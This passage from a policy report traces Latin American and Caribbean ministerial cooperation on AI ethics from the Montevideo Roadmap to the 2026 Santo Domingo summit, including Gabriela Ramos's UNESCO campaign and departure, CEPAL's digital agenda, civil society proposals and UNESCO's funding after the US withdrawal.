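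The other tasks have the same gap, although it matters less for some of them. A study of computing demand can be useful on its own, because governments cannot sensibly share the cost of a supercomputer before they know who needs it. In policing, a lack of knowledge is less obviously the problem, because a government may have its own reasons for not wanting to act.

### From principles to tasks, without a council

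The ministers moved from the principles agreed in Santiago to specific tasks. In 2023 they had called shared computing infrastructure advisable, and in 2024 they ordered a study of demand for it and ways to fund it. They had agreed in Santiago to begin analysing whether they needed new laws, and now planned a survey of existing rules and a method for drafting new ones. They had also endorsed better training data, and now promised guidelines on it, the only product they expected to take longer than 12 months. The 2024 commitments also came with a date by which progress could be checked, which the Santiago commitments had lacked.

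Muñoz nevertheless judged the region's initiatives mainly declaratory and non-binding, and pointed out that the region had no specialised supervisory institutions like those the European Union was setting up. The Roadmap gave the Working Group's members more to do, but it did not create such institutions.

Neither the Montevideo Declaration nor the Roadmap mentions the regional council that CAF and Ramos had pledged in 2022, and the ministers gave no reason for the omission. They may have decided that they no longer needed one, since a permanent group with a chair, a secretariat and a yearly meeting of ministers can do most of what a council of governments would do. Such a group also costs less and does not require 20 governments to agree on a founding document. But it is easier to neglect. The group had no budget of its own, and it relied on a secretariat supplied by two outside organisations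 and on whichever government held the chair.

### CEPAL's agenda and the other Santiago Declaration

A month after the Montevideo meeting, ministers and officials from the region met again in Santiago and adopted a second text called the Santiago Declaration, unrelated to the 2023 one. They met on 7 and 8 November for the ninth session of a conference on the information society run by the UN commission ECLAC (CEPAL in Spanish). ECLAC's *Santiago Declaration* (2024) mainly served to adopt eLAC2026, the latest version of a regional digital agenda that goes back to 2005.

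CEPAL's agenda is older and much broader than the UNESCO–CAF process. It covers internet access, cybersecurity, digital trade and public services, and AI is one subject among many. On AI, the governments in Santiago called for ethical frameworks that respect human rights and privacy, stay flexible and leave room for innovation, much as they had in Montevideo. They also recognised "steps taken towards a framework for cooperation" on AI, but did not name the ministerial summits, UNESCO or CAF. Brazil offered to host the next CEPAL conference in 2026.

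The recognition was one-sided. Governments had warned in Cartagena against duplicating eLAC's work, and in Montevideo the ministers had asked the Working Group to coordinate with eLAC. The overlap is considerable, because CEPAL's agenda has its own AI group and many of the same people serve both processes. Uruguay chaired CEPAL's agenda from 2022 to 2024 and then took over UNESCO and CAF's Working Group. The head of Agesic's information society area was scheduled to moderate a panel in Montevideo in October. In November, according to CEPAL, the holder of that post reported to the CEPAL conference on the digital agenda's results, including those of its AI group. A CEPAL director was also on the October programme.

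Outright rivalry is unlikely because the same agency is involved in both processes. CEPAL could sensibly handle connectivity and the digital economy while UNESCO and CAF handle ethics and national assessments. The Roadmap departs slightly from this division by covering computing infrastructure and digital skills, which fit CEPAL's agenda at least as well. The two processes do compete for the time of a few officials. A small digital agency that wanted to follow everything in 2024 had to prepare for Cartagena in August, Montevideo in October and Santiago in November, and its minister would approve another text supporting ethical AI at each meeting.

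## Ramos's departure and the Santo Domingo summit, 2025–2026

The ministers had agreed in Montevideo to meet every year, but more than 20 months passed before they met again, in Santo Domingo in June 2026. During that time, Ramos ran for director-general of UNESCO, withdrew her candidacy and left the organisation, and the United States announced that it would withdraw from UNESCO.

### The campaign for Director-General

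Azoulay's second term was due to end in 2025, and Mexico nominated Ramos to succeed her. Ramos's rivals were Khaled El-Enany, an Egyptologist and former minister of tourism and antiquities, and Firmin Edouard Matoko of the Republic of Congo, a long-serving UNESCO official. The 58 member states on UNESCO's Executive Board choose a candidate, and the General Conference then votes on the appointment. According to the UK National Commission for UNESCO's *Candidates for next Director-General of UNESCO announced* (2025), the three candidacies became official on 27 March 2025, and the Board interviewed the candidates in public on 9 April.

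Ramos used AI more as evidence that she could get things done than as a campaign theme. She told the Board that her strategy came down to inclusion, innovation and impact, and she concentrated on education, according to El Reportero de la Comunidad's *México aspira a dirigir la Unesco con candidata para construir puentes* (2025). She worried about waning solidarity, struggling development cooperation and inequality in remarks quoted in Mexico News Daily's *Meet the Mexican economist who could be the next head of UNESCO*. Kandaramage (2025), in *Leading UNESCO with inclusiveness, innovation and impact*, listed the global standard on AI ethics among Ramos's "groundbreaking achievements".

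Ramos made the same point in an article for South Africa's Mail & Guardian during the country's G20 presidency. She said she was proud to have led UNESCO's work on the AI framework, which she described as "more than a regulation" and as already guiding national strategies in more than 70 countries. The framework is voluntary, so it has less force than a regulation. More carefully than some of her biographers, Ramos credited Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, a South African professor, with leading the drafting.

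Bab Masr's *After the withdrawal of the Mexican candidate* (2025) quotes a letter of 21 August in which Mexico told the Board's chair that it was withdrawing Ramos's candidacy "to promote unity among members and strengthen the organization". Ramos gave much the same reason in a statement on LinkedIn and said she had decided in close coordination with the Mexican government. Looking back on her five years at UNESCO, she mentioned its agreements on the ethics of AI and neurotechnology first.

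*UNESCO vote marks historic African–African contest as Egypt's El-Enany emerging as frontrunner* (El-Gundy, 2025), an article for Egypt's state-owned Ahram, reported that the withdrawal followed negotiations with Egypt and gave El-Enany's campaign a powerful push. This is compatible with the official reason, since a government that expects to lose may well prefer to withdraw in the name of unity. The article did not report what, if anything, Mexico received in return.

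El-Enany already had the backing of the African Union, the Arab League and France. On 6 October the Board chose him with 55 votes to Matoko's two (Irish, 2025, *UN cultural agency selects Egypt's El-Enany new chief*). The margin is little indication of how Ramos would have done, because by then Matoko was the only other candidate. The General Conference, meeting in Samarkand, elected El-Enany with 172 of 174 ballots, and he took office on 15 November (Smedley, 2025).

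### An undated departure and a vacant post

The exact date Ramos left UNESCO is not public. IE University in Spain, which interviewed her for a podcast, gives her years at UNESCO as 2020–2025. She was still Assistant Director-General on 23 July 2025, when Oxford Policy Pod's *Shaping the AI we want* (2025) introduced her by that title, and her August statement reads as though she had not yet left. She therefore probably left between late August and the end of the year.

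Months later, UNESCO still had no permanent successor to Ramos. *ユネスコ事務局（本部）の組織* (2026), an organisation chart from Japan's education ministry (MEXT), marks the post as vacant in April 2026 and gives Lidia Brito's name in brackets, apparently as acting head. Brito, a Mozambican, was already Assistant Director-General for Africa and external relations, and the chart also marks the top natural sciences post as vacant, with her name in brackets. She was apparently covering three sectors, so she probably had little time for Latin American AI policy. It is unclear whether El-Enany has since filled Ramos's former post.

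Several people now do the public speaking that Ramos used to do. After the Santo Domingo summit, Fernández Polcuch and Lemaistre, who head UNESCO's Montevideo and Havana offices, made the case for the regional agenda in *Dar forma a una IA para las personas* (2026). Gisselle Burbano, who leads the Montevideo office's work on AI ethics in Latin America, explained the summit to the press. Åsa Regnér, a Deputy Director-General, spoke at the opening of UNESCO's fourth Global Forum on the Ethics of AI, in Riyadh in September 2026. She said that governance was struggling to keep pace with AI and called for more international cooperation, according to Xinhua's *UNESCO's AI ethics forum opens in Riyadh, calls for practical governance* (2026). Ramos had given a keynote at the first forum, in Prague. Regnér outranks an Assistant Director-General, the post Ramos held, so headquarters has not obviously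 downgraded the subject.

### A summit almost nine months late

The Dominican Republic was chosen as host at the Montevideo summit. Dominican Today's *Dominican Republic to host third AI Ethics Ministerial Summit* (2024) reported that "the 20 countries present" made the decision unanimously, adding to the conflicting counts of attendance there. Bartolomé Pujals, the head of OGTIC, the Dominican government's technology office, wanted the next meeting to be more practical. He proposed sessions on successful projects, a portfolio of cooperation projects and work on an AI model in Dominican Spanish.

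On 15 September 2025, Dominican Today announced in *Santo Domingo to host regional summit on AI ethics in October 2025* (2025) that the summit would take place on 2 and 3 October. OGTIC, CAF and UNESCO were to organise it as an in-person event with a live broadcast. It eventually took place on 25 and 26 June 2026.

The organisers do not appear to have explained the delay in public. There is no evidence that the upheaval at UNESCO caused it, although the October dates fell in the week before the Board's vote. Ramos's withdrawal is an especially weak explanation, because the October dates were announced more than three weeks after it. Her departure from the post could have mattered more, but without a date for it or a statement from the hosts, this is only a guess.

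Because of the delay, when the 12 months allowed for nearly all of the work in the 2024–2025 Roadmap ran out, the ministers had no meeting at which to ask the Working Group what had been done.

### What the ministers adopted in Santo Domingo

Attendance is again unclear. *Latin America unites on ethical AI roadmap* (2026), an article on the science news site SciDev.Net, refers to both 20 countries and "more than 20" without listing them, so it is impossible to tell whether the governments missing from Montevideo returned.

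The ministers adopted a declaration and a second Roadmap, for 2026–2027. According to *Santo Domingo Declaration* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI policy database, they presented the new Roadmap as a move from planning to active implementation. They kept the five priority areas and again gave themselves 12 months. The table groups the outputs by subject.

| Priority area | Outputs named for 2026–2027 | Change from 2024–2025 |
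|---|---|---|
| Governance and regulation | Regional Group of Specialists in Disinformation and AI; a playbook for rapid responses to disinformation | An expert group follows the planned subgroup on disinformation; no named output on surveying or drafting AI rules |
| Talent and the future of work | Open course on AI skills | A course instead of a literacy framework and workshops for officials |
| Protection of vulnerable groups | Training on gender in AI and public policy | Gender stays; no named output on racism or public security |
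| Environment, sustainability and climate change | None named | The earlier Roadmap had a guide and a study |
| Infrastructure | Regional standard for data infrastructure; studies and workshops on technological infrastructure and data sandboxes (controlled settings for trying out uses of data) | A common standard goes further than guidelines; computing is still at the stage of studies |

Some of the gaps may be in the summaries rather than the Roadmap, because the OECD lists only examples of outputs. SciDev.Net reports a course on AI skills and separate training on gender, while the OECD describes a single online course on bringing gender into AI work. If the OECD is right, none of the reported outputs is specifically for jobs and skills, even though Luciana Benotti, a language-model specialist at Argentina's National University of Córdoba, told SciDev.Net that regional coordination on work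 was badly needed. She said AI was making it harder for technology graduates to find junior jobs and was raising the pressure on experienced staff.

The study on racism and public security appears to have disappeared. That would be the biggest loss, because a course on gender can't replace an examination of how police forces use AI. Pujals's model in Dominican Spanish is also not among the named outputs.

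The ministers went furthest on disinformation. The new group will bring together technical specialists, academics and people from international organisations to monitor disinformation, gather evidence and develop tools for a coordinated response. Burbano argued for it on the grounds that the region votes often and uses social networks heavily, so AI can amplify false stories at the worst moments. Benotti said there is no mathematical way to separate the true from the false in what generative models produce, which limits what such a group can do. A playbook is therefore more sensible than a promise of automatic detection, since officials can agree in advance on who checks a suspicious recording and who warns the public. They would still have to settle who decides what counts as disinformation, which is delicate when the government is itself a candidate in the election.

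The ministers' decisions on organisation largely repeated those they had made in Montevideo. They made the Working Group a permanent body that monitors the Roadmap, and they made the summit an annual event. Repeating the promise of an annual summit may have been useful after a year without one, but it also shows how weak the earlier commitment was. If the governments keep to it, the next summit will be due around June 2027, when the new 12 months end.

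Federico Lecumberry, a machine-learning professor at Uruguay's University of the Republic who did not attend, welcomed the work on disinformation but told SciDev.Net that the word "sovereignty" was missing from the agreement. He meant the use of knowledge produced by and for the region. Sovereignty had been a theme of both earlier summits, so its omission is a real change. The new infrastructure commitments could still reduce dependence on foreign suppliers, but only if funding covers more than studies and workshops.

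### What the 2024–2025 Roadmap achieved

The ministers reviewed the earlier Roadmap favourably but in very general terms. According to the OECD's summary, they valued its results and said it had enabled progress on regional instruments for governing AI. UNESCO's *Latin America and the Caribbean Consolidate a Regional Roadmap* (2026) similarly credited the Santiago and Montevideo declarations with laying the foundation for the new agenda. Neither account links that progress to a finished study, guide or method from the list of eleven tasks. Some of these may exist, but because the programme consisted mostly of documents, a review of it should be able to name those that were completed.

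There is better evidence of progress on UNESCO's readiness assessment, which the ministers had wanted every country to complete. Globethics' *A Fair, Sovereign and Inclusive AI Governance* (2026), a paper from civil society groups and universities, names 14 governments in the region that have completed it. Brazil, Chile, Costa Rica, the Dominican Republic, Mexico and Uruguay make up one group. The other eight published their reports after April 2025:

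- Colombia, Ecuador, Paraguay and Peru in South America
- Antigua and Barbuda, Cuba, Curaçao and Jamaica in the Caribbean

This is a large increase from November 2024, when UNESCO counted only six countries worldwide that had finished and presented the assessment. The summits may have helped by giving ministers a reason to request one, but UNESCO was also promoting the assessment around the world, and Antigua and Barbuda was not among the governments listed at either Santiago or Montevideo.

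Fernández Polcuch and Lemaistre listed other results. With UNESCO's help, companies and the government in Uruguay created a business council on AI ethics, which the directors called the first network of its kind in the world. UNESCO had worked with tens of thousands of judges, prosecutors and judicial institutions in Latin America on the ethical use of AI. More than 30,000 people had enrolled in a new online course for teachers, although enrolment does not measure completion or changes in teaching. The directors did not attribute any of these results to the Roadmap, and the course was launched in 2026, after the Roadmap's period had ended.

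Burbano told SciDev.Net that UNESCO cares most about how many countries turn the new Roadmap's commitments into public policy, not about the number of documents. This stricter standard would be hard for the 2024–2025 Roadmap to meet, because a country can publish its assessment without acting on the recommendations.

### What civil society asked for

The Globethics paper was aimed mainly at the United Nations, whose first Global Dialogue on AI Governance was due to open in Geneva on 6 July 2026. Globethics, an ethics organisation with a regional centre in Argentina, consulted 30 civil society groups and universities through a survey, a webinar and a meeting in Santo Domingo on 24 June, the day before the summit. Eighteen organisations endorsed the final version, including Chile's Cenia, which had taken part in the earlier summits.

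The endorsers counted the three declarations among the region's strengths and recommended UNESCO's readiness assessment as a common diagnostic tool. Their criticism was that governments should go further. They asked for a binding international instrument with a monitoring body and regular reports from states. They also wanted independent regulators with the power to audit and impose penalties, and a formal role for civil society, with its own funding and protection against reprisals.

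Globethics and its partners were most specific about what governments should ban outright. Their list includes lethal autonomous weapons, social scoring, mass biometric surveillance, predictive policing based on profiling, and emotion recognition at work, in schools and at borders. They would also forbid AI systems from deciding on credit, jobs, benefits, migration or court cases without meaningful human oversight and a way to appeal. UNESCO's Recommendation contains similar provisions against social scoring and mass surveillance.

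The paper cites an index in which the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a US-based research group, raises concerns about facial recognition in Argentina, in Uruguay, which had hosted the second summit, and in the Dominican Republic, which was hosting the third. In the same index, CAIDP gives Uruguay 10 points for its AI policies, the Dominican Republic 5 and Venezuela 3. The paper calls this assessment independent, although CAIDP also endorsed the paper.

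The most useful and cheapest proposal for the summits is a follow-up mechanism that civil society and universities would run with member states, reporting before the next ministerial meeting. It would use public indicators, which would make it harder for ministers to approve a Roadmap without stating the results of the previous one. A related proposal, a public register of the AI systems that each state uses, would at least let researchers find out which systems the police have.

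Funding is also the paper's weak point. The endorsers wanted public funds, development banks and the large AI developers to pay for shared supercomputers, a regional innovation fund and a multilateral fund for data in indigenous and creole languages. They called their plan for technological sovereignty "measurable" but gave no amounts or targets, and they did not explain why developers would contribute. Their diagnosis is still persuasive: the region attracts only 1.12% of global investment in AI, according to an index Cenia compiles, and supplies low-paid data labelling and content moderation for models built elsewhere.

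### UNESCO without the United States

Funding this work will not get easier. In July 2025, while Ramos was still a candidate, the United States announced that it would leave UNESCO at the end of December 2026, a decision Azoulay said she deeply regretted (UN News, *UN laments US withdrawal from its educational and cultural agency*, 2025). The State Department objected to UNESCO's admission of Palestine in 2011, to what it called divisive social and cultural causes, and to UNESCO's focus on the UN's development goals (Cottiero and Haggard, *Here We Go Again*, 2025), but AI policy was not among its reasons.

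The United States supplies about 8% of UNESCO's budget, according to a Reuters story carried by radio station 97.9 WEVE. Al-Monitor's *UNESCO board backs Egyptian chief after US row* (2025) called the loss of this money a major blow to the agency's finances. UN inspectors were already concerned about how UNESCO pays for its work. Goitsemang (2026), in *Review of management and administration*, warned that without a coherent financing model and sustained investment UNESCO remained "vulnerable to external shocks".

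It is still unknown how much of the cut will fall on AI ethics in Latin America. The programme has some protection, because CAF shares the cost of the summits and outside donors have paid for readiness assessments, including Chile's. But donors tend to prefer funding projects that end in a report to paying the salaries of the people who keep a Working Group going between meetings. The long vacancy at the head of the Social and Human Sciences Sector, whether or not money was the reason, makes that work more fragile.

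### Ramos after UNESCO

Ramos has stayed in AI policy through research and advisory posts. She is a Senior Fellow at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, and a research affiliate of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Since 2024, when she was still at UNESCO, she has also co-chaired an international task force on how companies should disclose their effects on inequality. She sits on the mission committee of the food company Danone.

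Her publications on AI include the economic chapter of *The AI Revolution*, edited by Nicholas Fairfax and Max Rangeley, and she still writes regularly for Project Syndicate. In the podcast for IE University, she spoke more broadly about Mexico's changing ties with Washington, the decline of multilateralism and the work of keeping countries cooperating. Her Oxford profile highlights the Recommendation and the readiness assessments but does not mention the ministerial summits.
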